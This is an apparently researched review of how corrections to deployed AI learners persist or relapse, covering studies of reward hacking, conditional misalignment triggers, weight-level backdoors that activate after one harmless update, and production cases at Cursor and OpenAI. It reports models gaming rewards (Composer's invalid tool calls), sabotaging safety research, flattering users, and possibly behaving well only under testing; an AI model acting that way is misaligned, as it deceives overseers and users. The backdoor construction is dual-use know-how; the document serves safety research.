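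On the broad-trigger model, SFT lowered the misalignment rate from 29.5% to 3.8%. After brief SFT, GRPO reached 3.2% and PEARL reached 1.0%. Without the SFT stage, GRPO reached 0.25% and PEARL reached 0.13%. Most of PEARL's immediate advantage over SFT on this model therefore came from reinforcement learning itself, and the half-finished answers added little. PEARL also preserved most of the model's general ability. On multiple-choice questions without cues, the corrected model answered 53.3% correctly, compared with 55.2% for the original.

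### Durability under further training

To test how durable the correction was, He and colleagues trained the corrected models again, either on the data that had caused the misbehavior or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. The table gives exploit rates, in percent, for the narrow-trigger GPT-OSS-20B.

| Method | Before further training | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
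|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9 | 7.5 | 35.5 | 11.1 |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4 | 9.5 | 35.4 | – |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 9.4 | 36.3 | 12.4 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 4.1 |

The last column matters most to the operator of a deployed learner, who would normally stop supplying data that teach the old behavior. After SFT, ordinary training on unrelated problems nearly doubled the exploit rate, to 11.1%. But GPT-OSS-20B followed misleading cues 26.1% of the time before the researchers taught it to cheat, so the rise may be a drift back toward the original model, as elasticity would predict, rather than a return of the cheating they taught it.

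With Qwen3-4B, by contrast, SFT and PEARL were about equally durable after 500 cheating examples, but SFT held up better after 2,000. The researchers attribute this to corrective data aimed directly at the cue. Unrelated training left all the exploit rates low, and even cut the rate from 74.8% to 5.2% in the model on which GRPO had failed.

For the broad-trigger model, the researchers also gave the insecure code to the original GPT-OSS-20B, which provides the control needed to test durability. The table shows misalignment rates in percent. Both reinforcement learning methods followed brief SFT.

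| Model or method | No insecure code | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5 | 13.3 | 26.5 |
| SFT | 3.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.3 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.6 | 5.1 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning on secure code | 4.6 | 11.3 | 16.8 |
| Training to recognize its own text | 5.2 | 14.1 | 25.7 |
| GRPO | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| PEARL | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

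Most corrected models became misaligned more slowly than the original model did on the same data. Their relapse is therefore weak evidence that the old misbehavior had survived, because that data would also have taught it to a model that had never shown it. The slower relapse does not rule out survival either, because the corrected models had received extra safety training that may have masked any misbehavior that remained. Unrelated reasoning examples did not revive the broad misbehavior.

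A low initial misalignment rate did not reliably predict a low rate later. On 48 additional questions, Prefix-SFT started with a lower misalignment rate than PEARL (1.2% against 1.6%) but ended with a much higher one (12.5% against 2.0%). PEARL also did better when other judge models rated the answers. Part of PEARL's advantage comes from generating up to three times as many answers per question as GRPO. When He and colleagues had both methods generate the same number of answers and left out the SFT stage, the misalignment rate after 18,000 insecure examples was 0.12% with PEARL and 1.50% with GRPO.

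PEARL needs examples of the old behavior, so an operator using it would have to keep a copy of the uncorrected model. It also needs a judge that can recognize the old behavior, which is harder when the fault is subtle.

### When the edit remains and the behavior returns

None of these durability tests looked inside the models. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) did so in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* Activation steering finds a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a behavior, then strengthens or removes it. To make the change permanent, an engineer can edit the weights directly:

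W′ = W − d dᵀ W

Here W is a weight matrix and d is the direction, scaled to length one. The output of the edited matrix W′ has no component along d.

Researchers removed or weakened the direction for refusal in five models, which reduced the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Refusing such requests is desirable, but here it represents the old behavior, and the edit represents the correction. They then fine-tuned the models on a general collection of example answers, only about 0.1% of which were refusals. Refusal rates rose again to between 45% and 86%, with an average of 61%.

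Fine-tuning barely changed the edit itself, restoring on average 0.4% of what the edit had removed along the direction, and never more than 0.8%. The models had therefore regained the behavior through some other mechanism, perhaps existing circuits that the edit had not changed. An operator who checked only the edited weights would have concluded that the correction was intact. Inspecting a network can reveal that old mechanisms remain, but finding an edit intact does not establish that the old behavior is gone.

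Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a model of human preferences rates highly, left refusals at 7%. Glass and colleagues caution against comparing RLHF with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because the two used different data and settings, but note that RLHF gave a much sparser signal to refuse. RLHF can reinforce only the answers that the model produces, and these models had almost stopped producing refusals, whereas SFT trained them on example refusals.

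The researchers also edited the models to give shorter answers, which the later training data did little to oppose. Average length fell from 108 to 61 tokens (words or word fragments) and rose only to 69 after SFT. Three models kept the whole effect, but one lost most of it and one lost all of it, so a correction can be lost even when the later data opposes it only weakly.

### Conditions that the corrective data missed

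Standard tests can make a correction look quick and complete. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned a model on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, after which 28.5% of its answers to 56 open questions were misaligned. A further 107 training steps on corrected medical answers, an eighth of the 857 steps in the original fine-tuning, lowered this to 2.4%. Correct answers to different medical questions worked about as well (2.5%), but the same number of steps on ordinary chat left the rate at 14.9%.

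Epifano also compared ways of repairing the data before training. Deleting half of the bad examples lowered the misalignment rate only to 26.3%, while replacing them with correct answers lowered it to 14.1%. Recomputing the stored rewards in a replay buffer, instead of emptying it, similarly corrects old data rather than deleting it.

These tests did not use prompts that resembled the original bad data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used such prompts in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. On ordinary questions, the corrected model gave almost no misaligned answers. When it was told to format its answers as Python code, the rate was about ten times as high, but still only 0.41%, or about three answers in 800. This correction had therefore removed most of the conditional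 misbehavior too.

Mixing good and bad data in a single round of training left far more of the misaligned behavior in place. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when the coding instruction was present. A deployed learner whose replay buffer combines corrected and uncorrected records trains on a similar mixture, so it might behave well in tests but badly in the situations that the uncorrected records describe.

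The relevant cue can be hard to guess. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. None of the model's responses were misaligned when a message mentioned boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% were when it mentioned a fishing trip. Operators can include such cues in their tests if they know what the old training data looked like, but otherwise they may never find them.

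### Correction after reward hacking

The fine-tuning studies above taught misbehavior through examples, but a deployed learner is more likely to acquire it from a flawed reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave models information about reward hacks, then trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks whose reward could be exploited. The models learned to exploit it, and at about the same point they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research.

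The researchers then applied RLHF with chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks instead of only answering.

Of these results, this one is closest to the case of a corrected objective, because both the fault and the correction came from rewards. But RLHF added a new reward on a different kind of task, whereas an operator would usually fix the faulty reward and keep training on the same tasks. That training would cover the conditions in which the old behavior arose, so less of the behavior might remain.

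The Anthropic researchers had more success with prevention. They used inoculation prompting, in which they told the model in the training prompt that exploiting the reward was acceptable, so that it would be less likely to associate the exploit with general misconduct. Misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using the technique to train its Claude models. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced both the misalignment and the benefit of inoculation in a simple open-source setting. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), a team at the UK AI Security Institute, followed up the original result outside a production system in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

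*Shallow Beliefs* also tested replacing the prompt with fine-tuning the model beforehand on synthetic documents meant to implant a suitable belief. Behavioral tests suggested that the model had adopted the belief, but reward hacking still made it misaligned.

Dubiński and colleagues found that an inoculation prompt can become a trigger for misaligned behavior. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under such a prompt. When they repeated the prompt later, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a separate test with another model, including written reasoning in the training data also weakened the trigger. Anthropic's reinforcement learning used both the model's own answers and its reasoning, which may be why inoculation worked better there.

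### Good behavior persists too

Whatever makes bad behavior hard to remove can also protect good behavior. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model with rewards for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. These rewards applied to 5% of the training data.

The researchers then fine-tuned both this model and a version from before the reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. Both became worse at answering health questions, and their average scores fell by 0.26 and 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. On three broader tests of alignment, the model trained on good traits lost 0.10 on average, compared with 0.36 for the earlier version. Harmful instructions in the prompt also affected the model trained on good traits less than a model given the same amount of ordinary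 reinforcement learning.

The fine-tuning comparison doesn't show that the beneficial rewards were responsible, because the earlier version had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that large amounts of reinforcement learning might entrench behavior in general. In that case, a learner trained for a long time on a faulty reward would also be harder to correct. They also warn that someone could use PEARL in reverse to make misbehavior harder to remove. Even when an operator uses it as intended, a durable correction will be harder to revise if the new objective also turns out to be wrong.

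A model might also reason about how training will change it. This could slow a correction if it led the model to act in ways that protected its old goals.

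## Language models: what corrective fine-tuning disturbs besides its target

Training that stops the coding assistant from deleting tests can also change how it responds to a request for malware, or how readily it admits a mistake. Like the delivery robot's skills, these behaviors depend on shared weights, and the corrective data usually cover only one of them. If none of the examples contains a harmful request, nothing in training counteracts an update that happens to weaken refusals.

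Catastrophic forgetting can remove a language model's safety training as well as its skills, and unlike a temporary drop, the loss does not reverse as training continues. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which overfitting a model on as few as ten harmless examples made it comply with harmful requests.

Multiple-choice tests can miss this damage. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned a model on new tasks. Most of the decline appeared in tests where the model writes its own answer, including tests of refusals, while scores on multiple-choice tests, including one of truthfulness, stayed comparatively stable. A model that can still pick the true answer from a list may no longer write true answers, so an operator should test honesty in free text too.

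### KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far training has moved a model's answers:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) )

Here p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that two models give to answer y, and the sum runs over all answers. The result, measured in nats, is zero if the models agree and large if q rarely gives answers that p gives often.

Suppose the assistant can fix a bug either by editing a function or by adding a new one, and the old model edits 90% of the time. If training changes the split to 50:50, the divergence of the new model from the old is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If edits fall to 1% instead, the divergence is 3.82. Swapping the old and new models in the formula changes 3.82 to 2.22, so the direction of the comparison matters.

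### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

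Researchers trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), varying the settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left earlier abilities nearly unchanged, while SFT substantially reduced them. The difference was largest in mathematics.

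The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀‖π), the KL divergence between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π, averaged over prompts from the new task. An operator can measure this during training without testing any old ability. In a small network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. In the language models, the figure for KL divergence was 71%.

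Reinforcement learning was not essential for limiting forgetting. In the digit task, the researchers could calculate which correct labels required the smallest KL divergence, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They also compared four training methods on the chemistry task. The two that used the model's own current outputs (on-policy data) changed the model less and caused less forgetting than the two that used outside data, whether or not the methods also penalized wrong answers.

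For rewards of 0 or 1, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient converges to the successful policy closest to the starting one. Suppose the assistant fixes a bug by editing existing code 54% of the time, fixes it by adding a function 6% of the time, and fails 40% of the time. The closest policy that always succeeds keeps the same ratio between the two fixes, with 90% edits and 10% additions, and its KL divergence from the starting policy, KL(π‖π₀), is 0.51. SFT on examples that always add a function also produces a policy that always succeeds, but its divergence is 2.81.

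The theorem assumes that any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed, which is not generally true of neural networks. It also concerns minimizing KL(π‖π₀), whereas the best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀‖π). This difference mattered little in the digit task, where KL(π‖π₀) still explained 93% of the variation in forgetting. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot explain why a larger divergence on the new task damages old abilities, and that they did not test the largest models.

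### Replications and the learning-rate objection

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their tests of retained abilities included refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. They also found a remedy that takes less computation. SFT caused substantially less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, but generating them only once, before training, was not enough.

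Outside examples do less damage when they resemble the model's own answers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a Gemma model forgot more broadly than a Qwen model, and attributes this to the fact that both models' training examples came from a larger Qwen model. The Qwen model trained with supervised fine-tuning even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning on one difficult science benchmark.

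*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDFT, a method that turns outside examples into on-policy training by using one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes a worked example and the student's does not, and training moves the student's answers toward the teacher's. On a tool-use task, the model solved 42% of problems without an example and all of them with one. The teacher diverged from the original model by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with supervised fine-tuning. With SDFT, a single model learned three skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) extends the approach to small models.

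Joshi and colleagues object that much of the forgetting blamed on SFT comes from high learning rates. On the tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced SFT's new skill by about one percentage point but preserved nine points of earlier ability. They then chose settings for SFT and SDFT based on the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in earlier abilities. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B in percentage points.

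| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss of earlier abilities | SDFT: gain | SDFT: loss of earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SDFT was clearly better only on the bar exam, although it tolerated a wider range of learning rates. The objection weakens the claim that SFT must cause forgetting, but it doesn't refute the link between forgetting and KL divergence, since a lower learning rate may keep the model closer to where it started. Joshi and colleagues found no warning signs in the size of the weight changes or in the training loss, but they do not list KL divergence among the signals they tracked.

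In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) challenge that link more directly. Their model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier abilities than their SFT model, despite a larger KL divergence. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that the original model had used for chemistry questions, compared with 52% after SFT. However, they measured divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one, and they tested a single small model that had gone through SFT before reinforcement learning. The attention heads they traced served the new task, so their survival is weak evidence about refusals or other old abilities.

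### When staying close preserves the fault

If staying close to the old model protects its abilities, it might also protect the behavior the operator wants to remove. In the bug-fixing example, the assistant's needless shift from 90% edits to 1% had a divergence of 3.82. If the old model had instead deleted the test 90% of the time, reducing that to 1% would be the purpose of the correction, but the divergence would still be 3.82.

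A penalty on KL divergence therefore limits both wanted and unwanted changes and, as the earlier two-action example showed, can make old behavior permanent. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) makes the same point about a language model's bad outputs. According to *ARMOR* (2026), an extremely strong penalty acts uniformly on every departure from the reference model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a penalty helps when the starting model is capable but can obstruct learning when it is weak. A model with an entrenched fault is weak in this sense on the prompts that trigger it.

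The conflict is much milder when the correction is narrow. Removing a behavior that has probability p on some prompt requires a KL(π‖π₀) of at least ln(1/(1 − p)) on that prompt. If an assistant deletes a test with probability 0.9 on one request in a hundred and never on the rest, the minimum is 2.30 on those requests but only 0.023 averaged over all requests. The assistant can stop deleting tests and otherwise remain almost the same, though training may change it more than this minimum requires.

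The experiments also show that retention does not require a penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues used none in *RL's Razor*, and Chen and colleagues found that a penalty made little difference in most of their comparisons. PEARL, the corrective method that trains a model on its own answers and on continuations of its bad answers, suppressed cheating and preserved general ability.

On-policy learning works poorly when the fault dominates, as GRPO's failure on the small Qwen model showed. Small changes outside the training prompts are also a drawback if the fault extends beyond those prompts. This may partly explain why Anthropic's chat-based training left misalignment in agentic tasks, although nobody measured KL divergence there.

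Where a penalty is useful, the operator can choose what it protects. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows in a simple model that training toward a mixture of old and new behavior preserves the old behavior, whereas SFT on new data alone eventually eliminates it. Someone has to sort the old behavior first, because the mixture should include only the parts worth keeping.

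### Sorting old examples under a new policy

TRACE, a method for realigning a model after its developer's rules change, does this sorting automatically. Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025), in *The Realignment Problem*, start from the old training data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. A stronger model checks both answers against the new policy:

- If the preferred answer still complies, the pair stays as it is.
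- If only the rejected answer complies, the preference is reversed.
- If neither complies, training makes both answers less likely.

An answer that lost under the old rules may also be wrong under the new ones, so reversing every outdated preference would be a mistake. TRACE gives more weight to examples whose updates point in the same direction as the overall correction, and it applies a KL penalty only to the preference pairs it keeps.

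In one test, the new policy kept the old rules on financial crime and copyright, replaced a ban on personal attacks with an instruction to give blunt criticism on request, and extended the restrictions on medical advice to discussion of alternative medicine. This test is closer to a corrected objective than learning a new skill is, because some of the old behavior is now wrong. After TRACE, 70.2% of answers complied with the new policy, compared with 54.7% after an unlearning method called U2A.

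The 2026 version, Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues' *TRACE*, reports the effects of removing parts of the method. The figures are percentages for Llama-3.1-8B on a public safety dataset.

| Version | Agreement with new policy | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.7 | 70.2 |
| Without sorting | 58.1 | 70.2 |
| Without the KL penalty | 71.5 | 64.1 |
| Without weighting | 62.8 | 69.5 |

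The penalty preserved about six points of general knowledge and lowered agreement by less than one point. This is the most direct evidence that an operator can preserve old abilities without preserving the fault, provided the old data can be sorted.

Human raters preferred TRACE's answers to U2A's in 81.8% of cases on the same dataset. The 2026 version describes this as closing 81.8% of the gap to full retraining, but a win rate does not measure that. The 2025 paper is also inconsistent about whether the models in this comparison were being moved toward the new policy or back to the old one. Full retraining was more robust than TRACE to attacks that presented forbidden requests as fiction, which succeeded 11.3% of the time against the retrained models and 27.3% against TRACE.

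### One harmless update

A corrected model can pass every test of its answers and still change at the next update. Bakman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single training step on harmless data can make a well-behaved model misbehave. They call a model aligned if it never gives an answer from a forbidden list, and robustly aligned if this remains true after one update of any size on a given dataset. Under mild conditions, no test based only on a model's answers can distinguish a robustly aligned model from one that is merely aligned, even with unlimited questions.

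The proof uses the fact that different weights can produce identical answers. A model that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ turns an input of 1 into an output of 1 whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. One training step on that input toward an output of 2, using half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.01, raises the first version's output to 1.02 and the second's to 2.00.

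In a network, w₁ and w₂ become matrices, and W₂W₁ equals (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁) for any invertible matrix A. The choice of A leaves every current answer unchanged but determines what the next update does. Bakman and colleagues show how to choose A so that an update on harmless data makes the network give a forbidden answer to an unrelated question. The number of forbidden answers that can be hidden in a network this way grows in proportion to its number of spare hidden units.

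To test the idea in language models, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave well with their current weights and badly after a simulated update on 32 ordinary instruction examples. The table shows results for the Llama versions trained this way. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 for recovering facts the model was supposed to have unlearned.

| Data for the single update | Safe answers to harmful requests | Correct trivia answers | Recovery of unlearned facts |
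|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0 |
| The same 32 examples | 8.5% | 6.2% | 1 |
| Other examples from that collection | 9.4% | 8.1% | 1 |
| A different instruction collection | 22.3% | 52.6% | 1 |
| School mathematics problems | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0 |

The trigger carried over to similar data but mostly failed on mathematics. At a tenth of the step size, Bakman and colleagues could not produce a model that both passed the initial tests and changed sharply afterward. The original Llama model hardly changed after any of these updates. The researchers do not claim that ordinary training produces such fragile models, though they suspect that milder forms of this fragility occur.

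The immediate risk is therefore sabotage. Someone could publish a prepared model, and an operator who built a deployed learner on it would set off the hidden behavior just by letting it learn. The theorem shows that no one can certify a model from its current answers, but an operator can still update a copy and test that copy before anyone uses it.

### How long a safety test stays valid

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that safety tests rely on people using the same model that was tested. If a model keeps learning after release, its test results gradually go out of date, even if nobody attacks it. For example, users often object when a coding assistant refuses a request, and many of them have legitimate reasons. An assistant that learns from user satisfaction may refuse less and less, until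 the results of its original refusal test no longer describe its behavior.

Testers cannot easily predict this before release, because the assistant's state after six months depends on a long chain of interactions, each of which affects what it does and learns next. A simulated history is unlikely to reproduce that chain. If the assistant learns from test sessions, repeated testing may also teach it to behave well only when it recognizes a test.

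The Initiative suggests logging what a model learns, separating the parts that learn from the parts that implement safety behavior, and requiring new tests when a model drifts too far from the tested version. KL divergence is an obvious way to measure drift, but a large, successful correction would also exceed a limit on it. That is acceptable if exceeding the limit only triggers new tests, but not if it automatically triggers a rollback. A low KL divergence would not guarantee safety, because a rare but dangerous answer barely affects the average.

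The best reply to the Initiative is that a model can keep learning after release without the operator releasing every update. The operator can train and test a separate copy before each replacement, as suggested for the delivery robot. Each test result then describes a fixed model again, as long as the copy does not learn from the tests. Even the coding model that Cursor updates every few hours reaches users as a series of versions. The Initiative also concedes that the most advanced models did not yet use large-scale continual learning when it wrote.

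Frequent testing can be done with only a few benchmarks. Joshi and colleagues chose the same training settings using three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusals, as they did using their full set of nine. Such a short list works for choosing settings but could miss a fault that appears only in particular conditions, such as the coding prompts that revealed hidden misalignment in GPT-4o. Each day of testing also gives the coding assistant another day to delete users' tests, unless the operator blocks deletions in the meantime.

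## Accounts of corrected production systems

Companies that correct a model already in everyday use have to weigh time spent testing against the harm users suffer in the meantime. Cursor has described how it handled this with a product used by thousands of programmers, and OpenAI with one used by millions of people. Their accounts show what operators do under pressure, which no laboratory experiment can, but neither company set out to measure a transition period.

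### Cursor's Composer

Cursor's coding model, Composer, is the closest of these cases to a learner corrected while it runs. Composer reads files, edits them and runs commands through structured requests called tool calls. In each training cycle, according to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

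The reward from users is noisy, so every update needs a large batch of data. In simulated training, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and comparing the attempts shows what helped, but with a real user it gets only one attempt. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which provides infrastructure for the training, adds that a failed simulation wastes only computing time, while a strange answer in production gives a real person a bad experience.

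One fault in the reward was that Cursor originally discarded every example containing an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded attempts never earned a negative reward.

To illustrate how strong this incentive can be with invented numbers, suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at some kind of task 20% of the time. A genuine attempt then has an expected reward of −0.6. An example with a broken call is discarded and leaves the weights unchanged, which in the simplest policy-gradient method is equivalent to a reward of 0. A broken call therefore has a higher expected reward than a genuine attempt on every task where the chance of success is below one half. Broken calls are never reinforced directly, but they become more common because each penalized attempt makes trying less likely and everything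 else, including a broken call, more likely.

Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken tool calls as negative examples. If a broken call receives −1, as a failed attempt does, a genuine attempt has a higher expected reward whenever it has any chance of succeeding. Because the model often made broken calls, the penalty should have taken effect fairly quickly, but Jackson and colleagues do not report how many versions it took.

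In the other, subtler fault, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, and it was not penalized for code it did not write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, which Jackson and colleagues do not explain, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing would have dropped steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the behavior.

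Jackson and colleagues chart Composer's edit percentage over time but give no figures in the text for how far editing fell, when the reward changed or how long the recovery took. The recovery could well have taken longer than for the broken calls, because learners are slow to return to actions they rarely try. If it had needed ten updates, for example, users would have worked with partly corrected versions for about two days.

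Both behaviors presumably reached users despite the tests before each release, since Composer's live training data come from versions already in use. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training at least makes cheating easier to notice, because users trying to get work done will not put up with it.

Cursor has also corrected rewards during simulated training, where partly corrected versions don't affect users. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes adding rewards when odd habits appeared. Composer had started to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments and to use only the terminal among its tools. The team also built separate tests for behaviors such as how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it leaves the code alone when a user has only asked a question. A model that never edited anything would do well on the question test, so an operator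 correcting a habit like Composer's needs to test for both too much and too little of the behavior.

Penalizing a bad tool call becomes less effective as sessions grow longer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that one failed call among hundreds has little effect on the reward for the whole session. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of available tools. It then applied self-distillation to that turn, as in SDFT, but with the hint in place of a worked example. This targets the correction more precisely, but Cursor published no comparison of its side effects with those of an ordinary penalty.

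### A suggestion system with a threshold

Detailed accounts of recommender systems whose ranking goals changed are hard to find. The nearest equivalent is another Cursor product, Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how they trained Tab to stop making suggestions that people would reject.

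A simplified version of the reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model should show nothing when p is below 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same number of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer.

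An operator could correct such a system by moving the threshold. Raising it to 40% would change the rewards to 0.6 and −0.4, so the average reward for a suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance would fall from 0.05 to −0.1. As with Composer's edits, the model would probably adapt more slowly if the operator later lowered it. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version of Tab and collect data for the next, but the published results compare only the old model with the new one.

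### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, runs on a succession of separately released models, but a fault can pass from one to the next if they share rewards or training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a mostly harmless example, a growing tendency to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the company found that many of the mentions were in responses to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, so the word was about 78 times as common per response there as in the rest of ChatGPT.

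A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style caused the rise in creature words. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without these words, and in 76.2% of the datasets the reward tended to score the answers with them higher. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

Some of the model's answers with creature words were reused as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the words even more likely. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics. Such data resemble a replay buffer carried over from one model to another. An operator who resets a faulty learner's weights but keeps the text it wrote could reproduce the fault by training the replacement on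 that text.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also filtered creature words out of training data and removed the reward that favored goblins. Retiring the personality reduced goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 without retraining, since users could no longer select the prompt that produced most of them. If those users switched to the default style, the figures above imply a drop of about two thirds. The other two changes could help only in later training.

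GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblin mentions. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this while testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the company added an instruction to the prompt against mentioning goblins. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces a post by the academic Ethan Mollick, who inferred from the instruction that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot.

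Laboratory studies have shown old behavior surviving corrective training. The return of the goblins in GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence of such persistence, because the model began training before the correction existed. OpenAI does not separate the effect of the reused data from that of any remaining faulty reward, and it gives no goblin rate for a model trained entirely after the correction.

The written instruction suppressed the goblin habit but did not remove it from the weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so users can see the unsuppressed behavior. Operators could use the same comparison to check whether a more serious fault remains.

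### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Creature words are easy to search for in training data, although OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Flattery is much harder to filter out. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version instead of waiting for the model to relearn.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

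OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals, but an invented example shows how a modest shift in those weights can reverse a model's incentives. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.6 on the user signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal makes up 60% of the total and the user signal the rest, the candid answer wins by 0.78 to 0.72. If the primary signal drops to 40%, the flattering answer wins by the same margin.

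OpenAI's explanation changed within days. Its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account added that several changes had each looked beneficial alone, and called this an early assessment. Neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time.

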